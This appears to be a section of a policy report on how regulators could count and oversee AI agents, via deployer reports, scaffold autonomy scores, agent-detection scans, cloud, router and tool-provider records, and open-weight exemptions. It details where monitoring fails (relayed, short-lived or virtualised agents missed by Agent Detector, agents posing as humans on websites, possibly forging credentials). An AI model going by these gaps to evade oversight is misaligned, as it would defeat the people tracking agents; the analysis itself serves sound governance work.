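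No official count exists of the agents that people have authorised to use large platforms, and the registry could produce one. Because it would count authorisations, an agent that someone authorised once and forgot would look the same as one that shops every day. The detailed records would go to the user. The FTC might see some of them in its regular compliance checks, but the summary mentions no duty to report totals. The draft is written for individuals dealing with large platforms, so it probably wouldn't cover the wholesaler's agent.

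The other proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would produce published figures, but about jobs. Warner and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced it in November 2025. Major companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would compile the figures for Congress and the public, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). CIO Dive reports that the deadline would be 30 days after the quarter ends. Certain private companies would have to report as well as listed ones, according to TechRadar's *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*.

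Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) lists what employers would count: people laid off because AI replaced or automated their work, people hired because the firm adopted AI, vacancies left open for reasons substantially related to AI, and people retrained because of AI. Only the employer could supply these numbers, because a model developer doesn't know why, for example, the wholesaler didn't replace a clerk who retired.

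The wholesaler may not be sure either. If the agent had taken over most of the clerk's work but orders had also fallen, someone would have to decide whether AI was "substantially" the reason. Fox News raises the related worry that the figures would depend on companies reporting accurately, and that the department would need strong verification. And because the bill counts jobs, a firm that ran ten thousand unsupervised agents without changing its staffing would report zero for all four figures. The bill does offer this debate a model for the procedure, in which deployers answer fixed questions every quarter and a public body publishes the answers.

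### Reporting autonomy from the code

An agent builder can't see most of its customers' sessions, but it has the scaffold's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could rate an agent's autonomy by reading its scaffold code without running the agent. They used AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents.

The method scores impact and oversight. Impact covers what actions the agent can take and what environments it can affect. Oversight covers how the software directs the agent's steps, when it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what the agent is doing. Much of this is explicit in the code. In AutoGen, for example, the `human_input_mode` setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never.

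Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. The table shows how many applications fell at each level of autonomy. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among the researchers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Attribute | Low autonomy means | High autonomy means | Applications at low / middle / high | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
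| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always asks | Never asks | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which is respectable for a first attempt. Agreement was lowest on actions, which is a problem because what an agent can do matters a great deal. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, which an outsider reading the AutoGen code can miss. The application's developer would know about these additions, which is a good reason to have builders do the scoring. But builders also have a reason to score themselves favorably, so someone would need to check a sample.

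The contractor could report that the invoice agent can make payments and send emails, can't run arbitrary code, and asks a person before taking certain actions. The contractor could do this once per version without looking at any customer's data. This would take little work, and it would work for an agent that runs entirely on the customer's own hardware.

But the report would describe the design, and actual use can differ from it. The wholesaler might change the approval setting after delivery. Some products hardly have a fixed design. AutoGen Studio, one of the ten, is a platform on which users build agents with varying degrees of autonomy. Having a human in the loop can also suggest more oversight than there is, because one agent may talk to the user while running sub-agents that never do. And the code doesn't show whether the clerk reads each request before approving it.

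The scores also don't measure how much each application was used. Seven of the ten applications were set up so that at least some of their agents never consulted the user. But one of the other three might have had more users than the seven combined, so this doesn't mean that 70 percent of AutoGen activity went unsupervised. To produce a statistic about activity, a regulator would have to weight each design's score by its usage, and only deployers (or, for some of the usage, the companies that handle their requests) have those figures.

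### Do deployers know what agents they have?

Many firms probably couldn't list their agents if asked, although the argument so far assumes they could. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026 partly for this reason. They say in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that organisations often can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are working in their systems, who made them or what they can access. An employee may have started an agent, or it may have come with a supplier's software. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding, verifying and monitoring agents.

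Survey figures gathered by Canale and Soulis suggest the same thing. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it. These figures cover all AI use, much of which is people pasting text into a chatbot. The evidence on agents is thinner and comes from a vendor. In nearly 10,000 developer environments, about half of the developers had installed at least one MCP tool server, and some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor also reports that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. It based that estimate on its own customers, who had presumably bought a discovery product because they suspected a problem.

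Canale and Soulis then tested whether a firm could find the agents it doesn't know about. Their program, Agent Detector, scans a Windows computer for signs such as a process running commands while connected to a known model service. It checks agents' configuration files but doesn't read what people ask the agents to do. When it finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but never blocks anything.

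Canale and Soulis tried it on 12 synthetic agents. Most of these were short scripts that held a connection to a real model service and sent harmless commands to the computer. The scripts used invalid keys, so no model answered. Three further programs were AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as a tool server with no model attached. The nine benign workloads included five routine developer jobs and three "behavioural twins", copies of the agent scripts that connected to an ordinary web service instead of a model. Canale and Soulis ran each test five times and counted a detection if it happened in most runs.

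| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Components found (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names of known agent products | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour: a script with a web connection that runs commands | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour: any program with a web connection that runs commands | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The behavioural rules flagged all three twins because each twin behaves exactly like its agent except for the service it contacts. Agent Detector could tell agents from their twins because it checks that service against a catalogue. It also found the agent that used a local model server, which no host or router could have reported because the agent's requests never leave the machine.

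The perfect score overstates how well the program works, as Canale and Soulis admit. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and when they repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11. They had also corrected two of its rules after it failed on some of the same cases. All the measurements come from one laptop, the first author's. With only 12 agents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 74 to 100 percent.

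They also tried three harder cases, which are not in the table, and Agent Detector missed all of them:

- an agent that reached its model through a relay missing from the catalogue;
- an agent that ran for five seconds and had gone before the scan;
- an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that runs within Windows.

Timing is a bigger problem than the table suggests, because the test scans came within seconds of each agent's start, while in normal use the program scans once an hour. Canale and Soulis ran one intermittent agent for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random moments, and the program reported it 15 times. If a similar agent worked through an eight-hour day, eight hourly scans would have about a 98 percent chance of catching it at least once, but the chance would be about 3 percent if it worked for only five minutes a day. Several model services also share their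 network addresses with unrelated websites, and the program can recognise a connection to one of these services only for the first few minutes. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that kept a single such connection open.

A deployer's scan could therefore produce a decent list of the agents that staff use regularly on company laptops. It would be a poor basis for counting sessions or actions, and it wouldn't show how much autonomy anyone had given the agents. It could also overcount, because some background services run whether or not anybody is using the application. The administrator scan on the author's laptop listed two such services as active. Agents that run wholly in a provider's cloud leave no trace on the laptop.

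The objection seriously weakens the claim that deployers can report everything, but it has much less force against the claim that they can report on agents they deliberately deployed. The wholesaler commissioned its invoice agent, pays for it and would notice if it stopped. A sensible reporting form could require details of approved agents and a separate account of how the firm searched for others and what it found. Without that account, firms would have to report only the agents they knew about, which would reward them for not looking for others.

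### The burden on small firms

The most practical argument against this position is how many builders and deployers might have to report. There are perhaps a few dozen important model developers, but almost any business can be a deployer. According to the European Union's amendments, most companies in the Union are small or medium-sized, and the majority of those are very small. Lawmakers also used the amendments to soften a duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because it burdened smaller firms. It would be hard to persuade those lawmakers to require quarterly statistics on tool calls.

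Supporters reply that a law can set size thresholds, and the American proposals already have them. The Hawley-Warner bill covers major companies, and the platform duties in the AI AGENT Act begin at 50 million customers. A threshold would probably exempt the wholesaler. Much of the remaining work could fall on builders, because a contractor can add a reporting function to its scaffold once for all its customers. The EU has mostly chosen lighter procedures over exemptions. Small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems may now use a simplified quality-management system, but the duty to keep logs for six months applies regardless of size.

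Fox News points out that if small firms fall below the jobs bill's reporting threshold, the figures could miss what is happening in local or niche industries. The gap could be worse for agents. Headcount has always been a fair guide to how much work a firm does, but agents weaken that link, and a company of five people might run more of them than a hospital. A threshold based on agent activity would deal with this, but a firm would have to measure its activity to find out whether it had to report. Spending on models is easier to check because it appears on invoices, but a firm that runs open-weight models on its own servers has no such invoices.

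Regulators could instead survey a random sample of firms each year, as statistical offices do with small businesses. The wholesaler might then fill in the form once a decade. A sample would give national estimates with a calculable margin of error at a small fraction of the cost, provided the firms surveyed knew what their agents were doing.

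## The case for collecting data from hosts, routers and tool providers

A regulator could get some figures without asking the firm that uses the agent. An agent on an open-weight model still needs hardware, which many firms rent, and it often reaches its model through a host or a router. To have any effect beyond its own computer, it has to use someone else's service. The companies that provide the hardware, model access and services keep records for billing, even if the customer has lost track of its agents.

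In the wholesaler's session, the email and payment services between them received all 12 tool calls, including the 8 from the model in the wholesaler's office. If the wholesaler rented that model from a host instead, a reporting duty on hosts and tool providers would cover every model request and tool call in the session.

Some of the necessary technology is already in use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of overseeing AI at the point of use and found that fifteen use technology that major providers already run commercially. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock all count the tokens in each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. But the ratings cover commercial services, and Ansari treats models on local hardware as a gap in coverage.

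Chan and colleagues proposed two ways to gain visibility into agents that bypass a central deployer. Compute providers, which rent out computing hardware, could look for very large deployments. Tool providers could refuse agents that don't meet visibility requirements, such as identifying themselves.

### What a compute provider could notice

Unlike a host, a compute provider may know nothing about the software on its machines. Under the proposal, the compute provider would do three things:

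1. notice that a customer is using a great deal of computing power;
2. work out whether the customer is running agents;
3. ask the customer to prove that it has visibility measures in place, such as activity logs.

Chan and colleagues focus on large deployments because they may contain vast numbers of agents and because renting is usually cheaper than buying at that scale.

Commercial providers can easily notice heavy use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes the records they keep, based on interviews with them. The last column of the table below shows how those records apply to agents.

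| Record | Do providers collect it? | What it could reveal about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who rents the machines, unless the details are false |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are probably training a model or running one |
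| How busy each chip is | Some do | The same, in more detail |
| Code, data and choice of model | No | Whether the model belongs to an agent, and what the agent did |

Recognising agents is much harder. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers could probably detect when a customer is running a trained model (inference) on a large scale. But a chatbot and a fleet of agents both run inference, and the provider can't tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Researchers have trained software to distinguish ten kinds of AI model from hardware records with 95 percent accuracy, though mostly on jobs they had set up themselves. Even if that accuracy held in practice, a provider with 10,000 large customers would misclassify about 500 of them.

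So the provider would have to ask the customer, and the answer would still be a deployer's report, requested because the customer's bill was large. That report would have some value, because the regulator would know whom to question and the customer could hardly falsify the number of hours it rented.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies report customers who use more computation to run a model than its developer used to train it, by some margin, unless the customer is trusted or has permission. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. A customer using a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to process about 45 trillion to be reported. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied just over 100 trillion tokens, which was the traffic of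 all OpenRouter's customers over roughly two years. A threshold that high may suit the proposal's purpose of catching dangerous uses of enormous computing power, but it would be useless for counting ordinary agents.

A lower threshold would catch more customers, but they could avoid it by spreading their work across several providers or countries, much as bank customers split a large deposit into small ones to avoid an automatic report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a plan in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data. If providers all reported in the same format, a regulator could add up a customer's usage across them, at least within one country.

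Providers that rent out machines would still miss small deployments. A thousand wholesalers with one rented machine each might run as many agents as a large bank without any provider noticing. Providers would also miss firms that own their hardware. They would miss a firm that rents a cheap machine for its scaffold and sends the model requests to a host, too, because the host's hardware does the heavy computing.

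### What a router's records contain

Routers can count small customers as easily as large ones, because they handle individual requests. OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation* lists what the company records about a request. If the wholesaler sent its planning requests through OpenRouter, each record could contain:

- the time, the model and the host that ran it;
- the application that sent the request, and sometimes identifiers for the end user and the session;
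- the number of tokens in the prompt, in the reply and in the model's internal reasoning;
- the reason the reply ended;
- the cost, and the number of web search results and page fetches.

There is no field for the text of the prompt or the reply.

The most useful field for counting agents is the reason a reply ended. A reply may end because the model has finished its answer or because it has asked for a tool. Tokens in requests that end in a tool call are called agentic tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated their share of all tokens without access to anybody's prompts. A regulator could ask for the same calculation every quarter, broken down by model, host and the customer's billing country, and a router could produce it with a database query.

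Agentic tokens are only a rough measure of what agents do. If the wholesaler sent all 50 of its requests through the router, and each of the 12 tool calls came in a separate reply, the router would record 12 requests that ended in a tool call and 38 that looked like ordinary questions. A session identifier would show that all 50 came from the same agent, but that field can be empty. The measure can also overcount agent activity, because a chatbot produces agentic tokens even if it only looks up the weather once.

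Like a model's developer, a router can't tell whether the scaffold carried out the tool call or whether a person approved it. A long gap before the next request might mean that the clerk was checking a payment or was away from their desk.

A person or a program has to read the text to find out what people use models for. Aubakirova and colleagues relied on categories that OpenRouter had assigned to about 0.25 percent of prompts and replies. OpenRouter's software sent up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt to a Google classification service, which returned labels such as programming or role-playing games, and the researchers received only the labels. This protects privacy reasonably well, but it may suit chatbots better than agents, because an agent's prompt often opens with the scaffold's standing instructions and the label may describe the scaffold better than the task.

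Aubakirova and colleagues describe this sampling as opt-in, with a discount for customers who agree. OpenRouter's current policy also lets the company categorise prompts from customers who have not opted in, but it stores those categories without linking them to the account. So statistics gathered "without reading prompts" can still come from a program that processes a few prompts, even if no person reads them.

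A router also cannot record requests that never reach it. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people commonly run small open-weight models on their own machines, so use of these models could grow while their share of OpenRouter's traffic falls.

### What a tool provider could require

The second channel doesn't depend on where the model runs. For the wholesaler's payments, it might work like this:

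1. The agent attaches an identifier to its payment request, perhaps as a short header.
2. The payment service checks the identifier and can refuse a request that lacks one.
3. It records the payment along with the identifier.
4. A regulator asks for totals or, after a complaint, uses the identifier to trace the agent.

The identifier could indicate only that an agent is involved, or it could point to a particular agent and its "agent card". This document might list the agent's underlying model, scaffold, tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it.

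The payment service is a particularly good source on the effects of agents because it knows whether the money moved, which the model's developer does not. But it is a poor source on autonomy, because it relies entirely on what the deployer says about the permissions on the card and the clerk's approvals.

An identifier also needs some proof that it is genuine. Chan and colleagues suggest that a bank could demand a digital signature unique to the agent. Ansari found that some large AI companies already authenticate tool calls within their own systems, but that no method outsiders can verify is in use yet. A wholesaler that runs its own agent would have to attach the identifier itself, so the payment service would have to trust the wholesaler unless an independent body had certified the agent.

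This channel would miss agents that only sort files on an office server, because they need no outside service. Agents could also choose services that don't ask for identifiers, and some shops might prefer not to ask if asking loses them sales.

### Counting the tools that developers publish

Stein tried an easier version of this idea by counting the tools that programmers publish. Anyone can do this without permission, whereas counting the calls that services receive would require the services to report them.

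Stein searched GitHub, the main code-sharing site, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from another user. Stein also added servers from the Smithery registry and checked two well-known lists, which brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and projects with no stars, and used a Claude model to discard projects that were not tool servers. That left 19,388 servers, which offered the 177,436 tools.

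Claude then sorted the tools in three ways:

- *By direct impact.* A perception tool reads data, a reasoning tool analyses it, and an action tool changes something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email.
- *By generality.* A narrow tool works in one defined setting, such as a single company's service. A general-purpose tool can act in an open one, such as any website.
- *By task.* Claude matched each tool to the U.S. Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks.

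Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples of this work. They agreed with Claude 81 percent of the time on direct impact and 78 percent on the broad area of work. Six of them checked generality and agreed with Claude 72 percent of the time.

Stein had no record of actual use, so it estimated use from downloads. Two large software registries publish monthly download figures, which Stein could match to 3,854 of the servers, or about a fifth of them. By this measure, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the published tools and 90 percent of server downloads.

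The rise in action tools is so large that some of it is probably real, but the exact figures are uncertain. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Downloading a browser server with twenty tools for clicking and typing and two for reading pages would count as twenty action uses, even if the agent only ever read pages. On one of the two registries, 13 servers accounted for 79 percent of downloads, so misclassifying a few popular servers could also noticeably change the result.

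The 90 percent figure may partly reflect who uses these registries. Programmers install tools from them, while office workers are more likely to switch on a ready-made connector in a chatbot, which isn't counted. On Smithery, which counts some use of its servers more directly, IT tools accounted for about 80 percent.

The study was part of a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. The authorities wanted early signs that agents were starting to make payments. Stein found that the number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. There was also a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency. The number of servers with payment tools grew 34-fold, but the total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools may have spread no faster than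 tools in general.

The method's main advantage is speed. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein recommends using tool counts for early scanning, then interviewing companies or asking for usage data where something looks important.

The download count leaves out tools that companies build for their own use, which probably include many of the most consequential ones. It also misses cached copies and tools that run on a remote server without any download. Downloads also don't show whether agents ever called a tool. A bank could learn this for its own service by counting the agent payments it received.

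Stein expects the method to become less useful. A tool that controls a browser doesn't show whether the agent is shopping or filing a tax return. If agents start to write their own tools as they need them, there may be nothing public to count.

### Surveillance

Collecting this data would also mean collecting information about the people who use agents. If an agent does someone's shopping, correspondence and banking, a log of its activity records much of that person's daily life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse such logs, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a few companies.

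Leaving out the prompts only partly protects customers' privacy. A router's records still show when a customer's software was working, which models it used and what it cost, and OpenRouter doesn't let users have their activity logs deleted. Ansari expects privacy law to be a bigger obstacle here than in the oversight of model training, because monitoring individual queries directly affects the people who send them. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), critics have also said that requiring cloud companies to verify their customers is incompatible with privacy rules.

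The proposed way to protect privacy is for companies to keep the individual records and give the regulator only totals, perhaps with a little random noise so that nobody could work out whether a given person was included. In some cases it may be enough to record that an agent used a service, without recording what it did there. Names would be available only for a compelling reason, and possibly only with an independent party's agreement. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information only on traders above a certain size.

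Newer technology might reduce the need to keep text. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect risks that become visible only across several interactions, even though OpenAI keeps none of the prompts or replies. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the data can stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI then receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI built its system to find misuse and was still testing it with early customers in August, but a similar signal could in principle include a count of tool calls.

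Aggregation is a good answer for quarterly statistics, which don't need anyone's name. It is a weaker one if the regulator also wants to trace a particular agent, because somebody then has to keep records that lead back to its owner.

### The power of a few companies

A few companies dominate the market for rented computing. Chan and colleagues argue that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society, and that a provider with poor security could leak the data it collected.

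Requirements set by tool providers create a different kind of power. If banks and shops accepted agents only from certified companies, people would have to use those companies' agents, even ones that logged too much or worked badly in the user's language. A wholesaler that ran its own agent on an open-weight model could be unable to use it to pay suppliers. The certified companies might also influence the rules in their favour.

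Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this. Standards could be voluntary at first, to test where they are worthwhile. Free, open-source software could let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves, and independent bodies could certify them. This would follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that helped make encrypted connections common by giving websites free security certificates. The law could also treat users more leniently in liability cases if their agents met the standard, so that services would not have to turn anyone away.

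Voluntary standards would be much less intrusive, but they would produce poor statistics. People with something to hide wouldn't join, and nobody would know what fraction *v* of agents the participants represented, just as nobody knows it for model developers.

Another proposal is to require identifiers only for high-risk tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, or only when larger businesses use agents. This seems the most promising compromise. If the rule covered payment services but not email, it would capture only 4 of the wholesaler's 12 tool calls, but those would include every payment.

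### Agents that use ordinary websites

An agent can use a service through the website meant for people instead of the interface meant for software. For example, it can open a bank's website, type a clerk's password and click the same buttons as the clerk. The bank would then record the payment as made by a human customer.

Chan and colleagues recognised this problem in 2024 but thought many developers would still choose the official interfaces because they are more convenient. That is less reassuring given Stein's finding that general-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. Of the general-purpose server downloads, 94 percent involved tools that can act, for example by controlling a browser. Stein suggests that consequential actions increasingly take place on the open web and on people's computers, where services can't easily tell an agent from a person.

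Services could try to detect disguised agents with better CAPTCHAs, but they would have to keep improving them as agents got better at solving them. They could also demand proof of identity for high-risk actions. However, an agent might forge or steal the documents, and even genuine proof establishes only who owns the account, since the owner could log in and then let an agent use it.

Stein's suggestion to require human authentication for large transfers and other consequential actions is more useful. If the bank sent a confirmation request to the clerk's own phone, which the agent couldn't access, it would have evidence that a person approved the payment, even if it never learned whether the clerk or the agent filled in the form.

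## The case for leaving open-weight and self-hosted use outside a reporting duty

Some people think part of this activity should go unreported. They argue that a developer who publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) can't know what happens next, and that what people do with a model on their own computers is their own business. They object that reporting rules assume a company sits between the user and the model, though few of them reject regulation altogether. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* makes a milder version of this objection, saying that policymakers often understand the control an API gives a company better than they understand open, distributed projects.

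### What compliance would require

An open-weight model is essentially a very large file of numbers, so only the software that runs it can send a report, and the user chooses that software. The developer may see how often the model is downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a figure of more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But one download might serve a thousand agents or never be used, and people can pass copies on.

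In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree that once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source. Several of them work at Z.AI, which releases open-weight models. They list this as a risk of open release rather than as an excuse, which makes the admission more credible.

A developer with a duty to report use would have roughly five options:

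- *Bundle reporting software with the model.* Anyone who has the weights can run them with other software that doesn't report.
- *Encrypt the weights*, so that the model runs only after someone authorises it. Whoever gave the authorisation could then count how often people started the model. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this for the most capable models.
- *Put an identifying mark in the weights or the output.* This might help to trace a copy that someone has already found, but it wouldn't count sessions, and users can remove the mark with some effort.
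- *Require reports in the licence.* *Beyond the Binary* (2026) doubts that licence terms offer much practical security, because people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.
- *Keep the model behind an API.* Z.AI did this for a while with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. It could have counted requests during the API stage, but not the use of downloaded copies afterwards.

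A strict duty would therefore push developers either to add surveillance that users can remove or to stop publishing weights. This is a strong argument against requiring developers to report usage statistics, but a weaker one against smaller duties, such as publishing download counts or passing on incidents that users report.

Partnership on AI's 2026 review found that scientific and policy guidance on reporting the impacts of open models "faces significant implementation challenges that reduce actual reporting". Tanjaya and Pratt described some of the obstacles a year earlier. Developers of open models couldn't monitor usage logs, and a report of harm might have to pass from the user to the application's developer and then to the model's developer. Nobody had agreed who was responsible for what, so each party could shift responsibility to another.

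In November 2024, none of the 12 developers that Tanjaya and Pratt examined had built tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders. Five of the 12 were included for their closed models, so openness can't be the only cause. Tanjaya and Pratt suggested that application developers and hosting platforms may be better placed to report.

### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, makes the argument most clearly in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). If a fraudster builds a website with Drupal, the fraudster is responsible for the site. The Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles privately reported security flaws.

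Buytaert divides responsibility for AI in the same way. The model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls what it displays about a model's origin and how it checks uploaded files. The product builder controls which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence.

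The essay is about preventing harm, not about statistics. If its principle also applies to reporting, it exempts only the developer of the open-weight model. The contractor and the wholesaler would both have to report regardless of which model the invoice agent used, so the principle doesn't justify exempting everything that runs on open weights.

Control over an agent is also an imperfect guide to who can report on it. A model's host has little control over the agent's permissions, but it handles every request the agent sends to that model. If the aim is to count activity, the reporting duty should depend at least partly on who has the records.

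### Privacy on one's own machine

People may run an agent at home so that the medical letters and bank statements it reads stay private. Tse and colleagues count keeping sensitive data on particular premises among the benefits of open weights, along with being able to work without a reliable internet connection.

Hosts and routers can reduce the records they already have to totals, but no such company is involved when someone runs a model at home. That person would have to keep a log that would not otherwise exist, or the government would have to put monitoring software on private computers. Either would be a large intrusion to produce a statistic. The AI Act already leaves personal, non-professional users out of its duties on deployers.

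The wholesaler has a much weaker claim. It may want to keep its suppliers' prices secret, but a quarterly count of sessions and unapproved payments wouldn't reveal them. Businesses already give the authorities accounts and payroll figures that they prepare on their own computers. The strength of such a claim depends on whether the use is personal. The server's location is a poor guide to that, because a person can rent a server for a private diary and a bank can keep one in its basement.

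### What the EU exempts

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* counts four open-source exemptions in the Act. The best known is for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a qualifying model need not:

- maintain technical documentation for the authorities;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
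- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage, and can't charge for the model. "Usage" appears to mean how to use the model, since no developer could publish how everyone uses it. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that a licence missing any one of these rights doesn't count. A developer that made reporting a condition of use might therefore lose the exemption.

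The Act gives no relief to models with systemic risk, however open they are. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, although they may have to learn of them from users, researchers or the press.

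A separate exemption covers AI systems, which could include a complete agent published for free. Article 2(12), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. A company that used a free agent to rank job applicants would still have the logging duties for high-risk systems.

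Regulators lose almost no information about agent activity through these exemptions, because the Act doesn't require any model provider to count sessions. But the exemptions would be a poor precedent for a law that did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the EU granted them because of the benefits of open models, including transparency, and cites a 2024 index in which open-weight developers were more transparent on average. The 2025 results are more mixed. Stanford CRFM gave IBM, which publishes open weights, the top score of 95 out of 100, but gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Even a perfect score for openness about how a model was built wouldn't show how many agents use it.

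### An American exemption that covers too much

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. House in March 2026. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission require disclosures about training data, known limitations, test results and computing power. Developers would also have to explain how they monitor incidents and say whether they keep data from people's use of the model, but they wouldn't have to report how many agents run on it.

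The bill's entire exemption reads, "A fully open-source model is exempt". The bill doesn't define "fully open-source", and OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved. Tse and colleagues say that most publicly released frontier models are only open-weight, because the release leaves out the training data and training software. On a strict reading, the exemption would cover few frontier models.

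Another flaw in the bill's drafting is that it exempts fully open-source models no matter who provides them. The bill applies to any company that "provides use of or services from" a sufficiently large or risky model, which could include a commercial host. But a host could sell access to a fully open-source model, handle every request and owe no disclosures, even though it has the records that the model's developer lacks.

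The bill also covers models with more than 10 million downloads a month. gpt-oss-120b has just over 3 million, well short of that threshold, though it might still qualify under another test, such as the amount of computation used in training.

### Three different exemptions

People who want to "exempt open models" may mean exempting the developer, a commercial host or the user. The last column below shows how many of the wholesaler's 50 model requests would go unreported if the exempt party were the only one able to report them. The figure for the host assumes that the wholesaler rents the open-weight model instead of running it in its office.

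| Who would be exempt | What it can see | Case for the exemption | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open-weight model | Downloads | Strong: it has no usage records | 0 |
| Commercial host | Every request it handles | Weak: it needs no new surveillance to count them | 40 |
| User: a business | The whole session, if it keeps logs | Weak, except perhaps for very small firms | 40 |
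| User: a private person | The whole session, if they keep logs | Strong: reporting would intrude on private life | None of the wholesaler's |

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) similarly distinguishes developers from hosts. It recommends that services running open models online monitor how customers use them, and that hosting services, rather than the models' developers, consider publishing transparency reports. The guidance also counts download sites as hosting services, but acknowledges that they may be unable to monitor a model that someone runs at home.

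### Would agents move to the exempt route?

Both sides worry that rules will make agents harder to observe. Supporters of an exemption fear that users will abandon any model that comes with reporting requirements. Partnership on AI warns that restrictive licences may drive people to more open alternatives and so reduce the use of the safest models. Buytaert argues that blocking a model's release does little good if people can get the model from another country. A reporting duty on American or European developers could be similarly ineffective, since users can download good Chinese open-weight models in minutes.

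Critics can reply that exempting self-hosted agents, but not agents on commercial services, gives a firm that dislikes reporting a reason to self-host. The wholesaler already runs one model in its office, so it could move its 10 planning requests there too, and no model service would then see any of the session.

How many firms would switch to self-hosting to avoid reporting depends on what they would save. Tse and colleagues point out that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Few firms would buy expensive chips just to avoid filling in a form, especially if the host did the counting for them. A firm with something to hide would value the exemption far more. The shift might therefore be small but still remove some of the cases regulators most want to see.

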